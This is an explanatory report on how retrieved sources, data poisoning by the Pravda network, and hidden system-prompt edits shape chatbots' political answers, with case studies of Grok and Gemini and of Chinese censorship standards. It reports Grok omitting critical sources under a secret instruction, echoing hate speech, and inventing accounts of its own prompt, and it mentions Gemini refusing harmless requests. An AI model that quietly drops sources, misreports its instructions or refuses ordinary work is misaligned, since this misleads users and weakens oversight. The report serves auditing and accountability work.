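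An embedder with 109 million parameters was enough to balance the answers of Llama 405B, a model almost 4,000 times its size. The retrieved documents needed an average lean of only 0.04 to do this, compared with 0.53 for Mistral's model. In another test, Kim and colleagues built a collection of 2,564 documents, half liberal and half conservative, and varied the mix. With the original embedder, Llama 405B's lean again changed linearly, so whoever chooses the documents can shift the answers without changing the model or the search software.

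Most people don't ask a chatbot to choose between two options after reading one document. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) describes an experiment with free-form answers about COVID-19 treatments. When the models received ideological texts as context, their answers mostly came to resemble those texts more closely. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a model reads several sides at once.

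Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* with 1,907 questions about American news. Each question came with three articles on the same subject, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers used language models to break the content into separate facts and flag any, including true ones, that could sway a reader by what they included or stressed. Five annotators who checked a sample of these labels reached only moderate agreement.

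In a subset of 500 questions, eight models repeated between 41% and 66% of the flagged facts, depending on the model and the political side. The evidence that they favoured one side is much weaker. On the full set, four models repeated 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more of the flagged facts from right-leaning articles than from centrist ones, but each gap could be due to chance. Several newer models repeated flagged facts from centrist articles at the highest rate. Supplying all three sides therefore seems to give the reader some slanted material from each, which is better than one side's version but not neutral.

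A short instruction to be neutral cut the flagged share of facts in a small Qwen2 model's answers from 10.0% to 6.7%, but it also cut the answers' coverage of the unslanted information in the articles from 54% to 43%. Further training to avoid slanted facts brought the flagged share down to 2.4% and coverage down to 21%. The answers became less slanted largely because they contained less information. In both model families that Lai and colleagues compared, a version with about ten times as many parameters repeated more flagged facts from all three sides.

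### The Pravda network

These researchers chose the articles themselves, but on the open web a publisher can try to get its own pages into a model's input. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that the network's real audience is AI systems.

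NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It wrote three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as fact. The Ukrainian president had not banned Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine.

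A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a far lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put each of 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, with no individual results published | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
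| Prompts | 15 claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a hostile version | Five adapted from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure Pravda stories |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the claims than on how often they linked to the network. The hostile prompts explain part of this. NewsGuard gave Deutsche Welle an unpublished figure for neutral or leading prompts, which *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025) reports as wrong answers in about 16% of cases. If that means 16% of the 300 answers to those prompts, roughly two-thirds of the answers to hostile prompts must have repeated a false claim. Asking a chatbot to write propaganda tests its safeguards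 but doesn't show much about what an ordinary user would see.

Even 16% is three times the later figure. The remaining gap probably comes partly from counting answers with a caveat and partly from the choice of chatbots and claims. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much each difference contributed. Wording may matter too. The later study's Truth Social question, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", does not assume that he did, and an appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda citations for it. By then, chatbots could also find NewsGuard's own report debunking the claim.

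The 5% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from 13 prompts that the researchers repeated 32 times each. Testing a few different claims could have changed it considerably. The rate also varied by product, with Gemini supporting a false claim in 13.5% of its answers.

Alyukov and colleagues blame the Pravda links on what they call data voids, subjects that reliable publications have covered so little that a search returns other material. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from NewsGuard's prompts or from the prompts on obscure stories, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. The prompts on the three widely debunked claims produced none. Most of the answers that linked to Pravda cautioned that the claim was unverified or disputed, and only four used the link to support it. Most of the 21 false answers must therefore have had another cause.

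This explanation fits the pattern of citations well, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, often called LLM grooming. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids, and a Lawfare article describes both accidental exposure and deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues answer that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and show no sign of picking neglected topics. A network that publishes about 20,000 articles every two days will be the main source on some subjects without picking them, because it writes about almost everything.

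Neither audit can show whether Pravda articles also influenced the models through their training data. Both tested finished products, most of which could search the web, so a false answer could have come from search results or from training. The remedy depends on which it was, because a reliable article on a neglected subject can improve search results almost immediately but cannot remove text that a model has already learned from. Blocking the known domains would only partly solve the problem, because the network keeps adding new ones and its claims also appear on the sites it copies from.

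Filling a void can take very little effort. Einarsson and colleagues recount how a journalist put a made-up claim on a personal web page and found mainstream assistants repeating it as fact within a day.

### Grokipedia as a source

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, is a more ordinary source than Pravda. It covers over six million subjects, and many of its articles are thorough and well organised. The Guardian found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 citing it. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, the questions concerned specific but controversial matters, such as the Iranian government's links to a telecoms company and the work of a British historian who had been an expert witness. Few pages compete for a place in the results on such narrow questions, much as with the prompts that led to Pravda. Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's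 content also appeared in Claude's answers.

AI systems still cited Grokipedia far less often than Wikipedia in March 2026, when the web analytics firm Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several systems and about 25 million of Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026) quote these figures in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April and early August. About 13,000 suggested edits were waiting for review, including one noting that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. An assistant that retrieves a Grokipedia page may therefore repeat an error that readers reported months earlier.

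*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. It was especially favourable to politicians on the economic right and harsher on socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia tended to favour. The models may have political leanings of their own, but the result is harder to dismiss as rival companies' models being biased against Grokipedia because Grok gave the same rating.

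An integrator who allows one encyclopedia and blocks the other is therefore making a meaningful political choice, and so is one who allows both and lets a search engine rank them. It is less clear how much either encyclopedia's slant affects the answers, because Elbouanani and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles, which is much more exposure than having one page in the input.

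### Forty missing passages

A customer can avoid the open web by having the model answer only from a knowledge base, a collection of documents the customer has chosen. Suppose a government department builds one for questions about rent control. It contains 100 relevant passages, 50 that support rent control and 50 that oppose it, all equally good matches for the questions people ask. If the system retrieves five of these passages, on average 2.5 will oppose rent control.

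Now suppose that 40 of the opposing passages never make it into the index. Ten opposing passages remain out of 60, and the expected number among the five falls to

5 × 10/60 ≈ 0.83.

The average understates the change. In the full index, the chance that all five passages support rent control is about 3%. In the reduced index it is

(50/60) × (49/59) × (48/58) × (47/57) × (46/56) ≈ 0.39.

So about 40% of the time the model would receive no opposing passages, and they would form a majority only about 3% of the time, down from 50%. The model itself is the same in both cases, so it would get the same score on a paired-prompt test run without the knowledge base.

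The department may not have intended this. Perhaps it has defended rent control for years and indexed only its own publications. Perhaps the opposing reports were scans that the software could not read, or they predated a cut-off that someone set to keep the collection current.

Ranking can have much the same effect without removing any passages. If the search component makes each opposing passage only a fifth as likely to come first as each supporting one, the chance that the top passage opposes rent control is 10/60, the same as if 40 opposing passages were missing. An inspector who counted the documents in the index would still find equal numbers on each side.

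Evrópuvefur's collection also had gaps, but they were easy to notice. Its articles stopped in 2013, and when they didn't cover a question, the model usually said it lacked the material. Reviewers judged that only 48.5% of the answers from the collection addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of those from the web. With the rent-control index, the model would give no such warning, because the index still has 60 relevant passages, more than enough to fill five places and support a confident answer.

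### What a reader can check

Links to sources let readers catch some problems. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs checked the Icelandic answers and flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of 187 web answers (35%). Most of their objections were about trust, often that a page was partisan or an opinion piece. But the reviewers knew the subject and were paid for each answer they checked. Other readers would have had little to alert them, because answers with flagged sources were not significantly worse at addressing the question, staying on topic or reading well.

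The developers had tried to prevent this by listing trusted websites in Gemini's instructions. In a separate run of the 287 questions with and without the list, the list raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Instructing a model to prefer certain sources is evidently a much weaker control than giving it an index that contains only those sources.

Omitted sources are harder to notice than bad ones. None of the 287 web answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The links under a single answer could not have revealed this, and the researchers found it only by collecting every citation and comparing the list with a national survey of news audiences. The survey also showed that the Icelandic outlets cited had audiences somewhat to the right of the population.

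In the separate run, RÚV received 50 citations with the trusted list and 50 without it, and the rightward tilt disappeared. The model and questions were the same and the prompt was nearly identical, but the researchers collected the citations in a different format and a few days apart. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources depends on the whole configuration. An audit of a developer's standard product may therefore be a poor guide to the version an integrator installs for a customer.

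They also warn that an answer can be one-sided even when each of its sources passes inspection. All five rent-control passages could be accurate, recent and from respected economists. If a contract required source attribution, a reader could confirm each passage but would still not learn about the 40 that were never in the index.

To find those, an auditor needs the list of indexed documents, the rules for excluding documents, and search logs that show what the system retrieved as well as what it cited. The auditor also needs a fuller collection to compare with the index, and someone has to label the passages by side. The test itself then takes fairly little work. If the index had the same gap on ten unrelated subjects, asking one question on each would show an average difference of about 1.7 passages, roughly four times its standard error.

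## Hidden instructions: Gemini's images in 2024 and Grok in 2025

A model may leave a source out of its answer because of an instruction in its system prompt, even when the search index is complete. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to leave out sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. System prompts can also set a model's tone, give it a character to play or stop it from discussing a subject.

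### Why one line changes every answer

Each time a user sends a message, the software joins the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the conversation so far into one long text. The model then draws its answer from the probabilities

P(answer | system prompt, documents, conversation).

Retrieved documents and conversations differ between users, but the system prompt is usually the same for everyone. Editing it can therefore change the model's output probabilities for every user, starting with their next message. Post-training strengthens this effect because it trains models to follow the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it.

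Changing a model's hidden instructions is quick and cheap because it requires no training. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, gave this as the reason Grok's answers could shift so quickly (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

A short instruction also affects questions that its author never thought about. For example, a model told to distrust the media may apply that instruction to questions about abortion or vaccines. Companies depend on this because they cannot write a rule for every question, but the results sometimes surprise them.

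Users normally see only their own messages and the model's replies. They can ask the model for its instructions, but it may refuse or make something up. *Position is Power* quotes a system prompt that Microsoft suggested to customers of its Azure OpenAI service, under which the model should "respectfully decline" such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent". If a developer and an integrator each wrote part of the prompt and the product develops a political slant, neither can easily tell whether its own lines, the other's or the combination caused it.

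### Gemini's images, February 2024

Early in February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to draw people. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures, such as ones of Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the images often downplayed or left out white people. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on 22 February and published an explanation the next day.

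Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to produce inaccurate history or refuse to draw any group.

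Many outsiders inferred that Gemini was rewriting users' requests. The chatbot used a separate image model, Imagen 2, to draw the pictures. A chatbot that works this way can expand a short request into a fuller description before passing it on. If it has a hidden instruction to vary the ethnicity and sex of any people, it might change "a German soldier in 1943" to "a South Asian woman serving as a German soldier in 1943", and the image model would then draw what the new text described.

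This would explain why the mistakes occurred regardless of historical setting, since a rule about people in general applies to both soldiers and football players. But Raghavan's post does not mention rewriting. "Tuning" could mean further training, new instructions or both, and a model trained to favour varied groups might make the same mistakes. The descriptions that Gemini sent to Imagen 2 would show whether it had rewritten users' requests, but Google did not release them with its explanation.

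The length of the repair doesn't settle the question either. Google could have deleted a faulty line of instructions in minutes, but it kept the feature off and promised extensive testing. More than one line may have been at fault, or deleting the line might have brought back the problem it was meant to solve, that the image model drew almost everyone alike.

Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith mistake. Both readings can be true, because by Google's own account it chose to show a range of people but did not intend the historical inaccuracies that resulted.

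### Grok, February to May 2025

Musk promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to what he called woke AI. His company, then named xAI, released Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, users noticed a line in its system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." The line was in the part of the prompt that handles search results, according to a post quoted by Latin Times (2025). Grok could therefore find a critical article and leave it out, and the links under its answer would not show the omission.

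Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the instruction. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. When Nolan's magazine, Fortune, put the question to Grok, the response was that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

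For several hours from early on 14 May, Grok told users of X, Musk's social network, about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said that "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X had made it give "a specific response on a political topic", in violation of company policy, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

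The company did not disclose the instruction's wording or who had written it. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, Grok wrote that its prompt had instructed it to accept the genocide narrative "as real" and to reflect this "even if the query is unrelated". This account fits what users saw, but it is poor evidence of the actual wording, because a model can invent a plausible instruction to explain its behaviour as well as copy text accurately from its input.

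xAI's two explanations have the same weakness. Each blames one employee, and nobody outside the company can check either. Even if both are true, they mean that one person could change the political answers of a widely used product without a second person approving the edit, twice in three months. After the May incident xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes, constant monitoring and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and their edit histories. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a repost of a report by The Verge, found that xAI and Anthropic were the only two major AI companies it checked that made their prompts public.

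### The July posts

In June a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On Friday 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. PolitiFact reports that over the holiday weekend xAI added instructions to the public prompt for Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them. Users soon noticed that Grok was citing the conservative Heritage Foundation and calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental".

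On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another post in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

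xAI's fuller account, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blames a software update made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. It had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the problem goes away. They pointed to three lines:

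- one telling Grok to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending "politically correct" people
- one telling it to pick up a post's tone, context and language and match them in its reply
- one beginning "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging"

Only one of the three instructions is about politics. According to xAI, the instruction to match the tone of a post was especially harmful because it led Grok to echo the hate speech in the threads it was replying to. A reviewer looking for partisan wording would probably have approved that instruction and the one about being engaging.

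Many press reports instead blamed the new permission to be politically incorrect. xAI's timeline is some evidence against this, because the worst posts began only hours after the old instructions returned. But the permission was also in effect then, and it and the old instructions may have reinforced each other. Outsiders could not repeat xAI's ablations on the full system.

### Testing Grok with its old prompts

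The New York Times measured how these edits changed Grok's political answers, using 41 survey questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters queried Grok through its API and supplied the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. This is a better test than comparing screenshots from May and July because the reporters controlled the prompt. If the underlying model stays the same, only the prompt or chance can account for a difference in the answers.

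| Prompt in use | Relevant instruction or event | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Before the July instructions | Would not say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Permission to be "politically incorrect" | Associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016 |
| 8 July | The day of the antisemitic posts | Called the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
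| 11 July | "Not blindly trust" mainstream media | Called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there are two |

By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes these results from the newspaper. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers sharply left, and xAI soon reversed it. On 15 July the company restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

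The counts alone are weaker evidence of a general move to the right than the headlines imply. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The division between economic and social questions is more informative, because random changes would be unlikely to differ by subject. It also suggests that xAI could not steer every topic at once, which is consistent with Grok having learned different leanings on different issues in training.

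The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The test is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant, but weaker evidence of intent, because xAI presumably did not set out to move Grok left on abortion.

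One change followed Musk's stated wishes more closely. After Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", which had long concerned him (WBUR, 2025).

### Who the model thinks it is talking to

Grok's case involved several simultaneous edits to a live product, but experiments can change one thing at a time. *Position is Power* tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2024, to see whether information about a user has more effect in the system prompt than in the user's own message.

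The researchers chose 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist", "Christian" and "union leader". For each one, they told the model that the user fit that description and asked it to write 200 words about each group on the list. A classifier then scored how negative each text was. The gap for a group is the difference between its highest and lowest scores across users. For example, if a model's text about centrists scores 0.6 for a socialist user and 0.1 for a centrist user, with all other users in between, the gap for centrists is 0.5. The researchers averaged the gaps over all 50 groups, once with the user identified in the system prompt and once in the user message, and subtracted the second average from the first.

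| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |

In every model except GPT-4o mini, descriptions varied more with the user's identity when it was given in the system prompt than when users stated it in their own messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest difference. It wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt said the user was a socialist, and that they "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation when the prompt said the user was a nationalist. When the same users identified themselves in their own messages, it described centrists mildly to both, as people in the middle of the political spectrum.

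The two versions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt contained "You are talking to" followed by the identity, and an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction is practically a request for a partisan description, so some of the difference in the answers must come from the wording. Isolating the effect of position would have required putting the whole system prompt text, including the instruction, in the user's message.

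A second experiment is closer to the work of a government office. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios about scarce resources, such as disaster relief, health care and organ transplants. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings moved further from the original order when the system prompt identified the user than when a user message did. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro put case B ahead of case C when the user's message said the user was Black, and reversed the same two cases when the system prompt said so. This experiment also included the extra instruction to stay true to the user's identity, but it is harder to see why that should affect which patient gets an organ.

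### Giving the model a character

System prompts often give the model a role, such as a friendly tax adviser or a patient teacher. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how such roles affect political answers. Seven open models took the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented characters. They took it again with the label "right-authoritarian" added to each character, and again with "left-libertarian", giving more than 260 million responses in all.

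The table shows the average shift each label caused, on scales from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). Each range covers the models in that size group.

| Added label | Economic score, four models of 7–8 billion parameters | Economic score, three models of 70 billion or more | Social score, smaller models | Social score, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-authoritarian | +1.42 to +4.52 | +4.67 to +5.55 | +1.36 to +3.71 | +6.87 to +7.18 |
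| Left-libertarian | −0.74 to +2.83 | −1.77 to −0.90 | −1.25 to −0.40 | −2.35 to −1.89 |

Adding a single persona label moved the larger models about seven points on the social scale, more than a third of its length. The largest shift Feng and colleagues produced by further pretraining on partisan text was six points, and most were far smaller. The models and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but adding the persona label required no training.

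The left-libertarian label had less effect, probably because most characters already scored on that side. It even moved three of the smaller models to the right on economics, perhaps because "libertarian" in the American sense implies support for free markets. An instruction can thus push a model in the opposite direction from the one its author intended.

Characters without an added label also differed in their politics. Those connected with business tended to give more pro-market answers, and those connected with history leaned left. An integrator who writes "you are an experienced business consultant" to make the advice more practical could unintentionally shift the model's answers on regulation.

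These results come from forced choices on a quiz, so they have all the faults of that method. Bernardelle and colleagues chose the labels to find out how far a model could move, and "right-authoritarian" is a much blunter instruction than a company would normally write. They did not test whether a character's politics would carry over into ordinary work such as summarising a report. A small trial with GPT-5.1 produced a similar pattern, so the effect is probably not confined to open models.

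### What a published prompt can reveal

Publishing system prompts worked fairly well for Grok when the cause was in text that outsiders could read. In February, users found the line about Musk and Trump because xAI did not try to keep its prompt secret. In July, reporters could date the instructions on media bias and political incorrectness to within a day or so. The Times also needed the old prompts for its experiment. Without them, it could have shown that Grok's answers had changed, but not why. Publishing prompts is also inexpensive, and the American order on neutral AI lets vendors meet part of its requirements by disclosing theirs.

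But a published prompt may differ from the text that reaches the model. xAI was already publishing its prompts when the old instructions returned in July. The company said they came from code elsewhere in the system, so someone who read only the public file could easily have missed them. The problem persisted in October 2026, when the Convovo researchers found extra, normally invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests during their midterm test. A developer's published prompt also omits whatever an integrator adds.

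Some political behaviour is not written into any prompt. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, users saw it searching for Musk's opinions before it answered contentious questions. When one asked about immigration, its reasoning included "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration." The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the official prompt contained no such instruction and called for sources representing all sides. xAI explained that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. Willison (2025) found xAI's fix in the published prompt edits, where a new line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". Those edits could not show what in Grok's training had led it to identify with its owner's opinions.

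Musk has also tried to influence the training itself. On 21 June 2025 he invited X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant claims that are politically incorrect but true, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). If xAI used any of the replies, they would have changed the model's weights, and the system prompt would not show it. Conversely, a prompt that reads as partisan may have little effect on a model whose training pushes it the other way, as Grok's answers on social issues suggest. Reading a prompt therefore can't replace testing the model with it.

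In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems. Simulated users revealed their politics through small talk and then asked for an opinion. On abortion, Grok 3 shifted its answers towards the user's views, whether liberal or conservative. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Grok's average position hardly changed between the two versions, so an ordinary bias score would have missed the difference. Timoneda points out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced such behaviour.

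Grok's record on climate change is similarly mixed. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, one researcher said that Grok made misleading claims roughly 10% of the time, unlike other major models. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 leaned towards treating climate change as urgent, only slightly less than a small OpenAI model did. Both findings may be right, because Grok's answers could depend heavily on who seems to be asking. Timoneda found that it accommodated climate sceptics more than any other system tested.

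### Detecting a change from outside

When a company keeps its prompt secret, outsiders can still look for signs that something has changed. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) asked a model the same few open-ended political or religious questions many times on two occasions. Their software uses an embedder to measure how similar the two batches of answers are on average, then shuffles the answers between the batches thousands of times. The test reports a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce batches as different as the original two.

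Kröger and Barkett tried this on a realistic prompt, starting from the one xAI had published for Grok 4. They compared 50 pairs of batches, 37 with an altered prompt and 13 without, and the test classified all 50 correctly. It was right at least 95% of the time in their other experiments, including one where the prompt gave the model a conspiracy theorist's outlook and included an instruction not to mention it.

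Running such a test on America.gov every hour for its first two days might have shown whether the refusals were chance or a real change. But the auditor must have started before the change, and the method assumes that the model itself stays the same. New model weights or new search results could also trigger an alarm. At the 5% threshold, daily testing of an unchanged system would produce about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would reduce them but miss some of the subtler edits. Even from a correct alarm, the auditor learns only that the answers are different, not whether they have become more partisan.

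## When a government chooses the data: Chinese rules and American agency deployments

Google and xAI decided for themselves how to instruct their models. In China, a developer must satisfy the state that its training data and its model's answers are acceptable before it can offer a chatbot to the public. No American agency has that power over the whole market, but an agency that buys a system can choose the documents, instructions and tuning data for its own version.

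### What China requires of developers

The Chinese government issued its Interim Measures for generative AI in 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes them as an extension of the country's internet censorship. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

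The working details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but the standard supports the compulsory registration process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some of the developers that follow the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

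The standard lists 31 risks. Eight count as violations of socialist core values. These include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the national image and harm to national unity, as well as terrorism and pornography. Another nine are kinds of discrimination. Most of the rest concern business conduct and individual rights, such as copyright and privacy. "Illegal and unhealthy information" in training data mainly means text that contains any of the first 29 risks.

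| Subject | What the standard sets |
|---|---|
| A data source, before collection | No collection if more than 5% of a random sample is illegal or unhealthy |
| The same source, after collection | No use in training if a new sample exceeds 5% |
| All remaining data | Filtering by keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |
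| Test questions | At least 2,000, with monthly updates |
| The model's answers | At least 90% of a sample free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | A set of at least 500 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | A set of at least 500 |

The 5% and 90% limits are in the main text. The sizes of the keyword list and the question sets come from an appendix of reference methods, so they are probably less strict.

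The 5% limit applies to whole sources, such as a web domain. Suppose a Taiwanese news site has 10,000 articles, and 600 of them, or 6%, support independence in a way that the developer classes as separatism. The developer has to leave out all 10,000, including the 9,400 on other subjects, such as baseball and earthquakes. If a mainland site of the same size has 100 prohibited articles, the developer may collect it, and a filter then removes as many of the 100 as it can find. The limit therefore does not allow 5% of the final corpus to be prohibited material.

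Sampling gives developers a reason to be stricter than the 5% limit. If 4% of a source's documents are prohibited, a developer that checks 100 at random will find more than five prohibited ones about 21% of the time. If 6% are prohibited, the source will still pass about 44% of the time. A company that worries about a later inspection might avoid sources anywhere near the limit.

Developers may use foreign data, which for this purpose includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but they must "reasonably" combine it with domestic data. The standard gives no ratio. In post-training, the people who label training examples must pass an assessment, and at least one reviewer must approve each example meant to make the model safer. The standard's suggested measures include using the test questions to improve the model and then testing it again.

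A company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The model must not refuse a set of questions about the country's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 on each subject. It may decline only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit prohibited content. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness measure served much the same purpose, but the Chinese standard also requires nine out of ten of the model's answers to stay within the state's limits.

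CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. There is some evidence of enforcement, though it comes from the regulator. Pan and Xu quote its report on a campaign from April to July 2025, which says that the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and wrote strict rules for its web crawler. CSET has also translated a draft companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes that the standard treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

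### What Chinese models refuse and repeat

Pan, at Stanford, and Xu, at Princeton, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about events that China had censored on social media or people whose Wikipedia pages it had blocked. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of them, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

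The Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weak technology can't explain the whole difference. Language doesn't explain it either, because the difference between the Chinese and American models was much larger than the difference between Chinese and English answers, though all the models refused more often in Chinese. If the text available in Chinese were the main cause, the American models should have refused much more often in Chinese.

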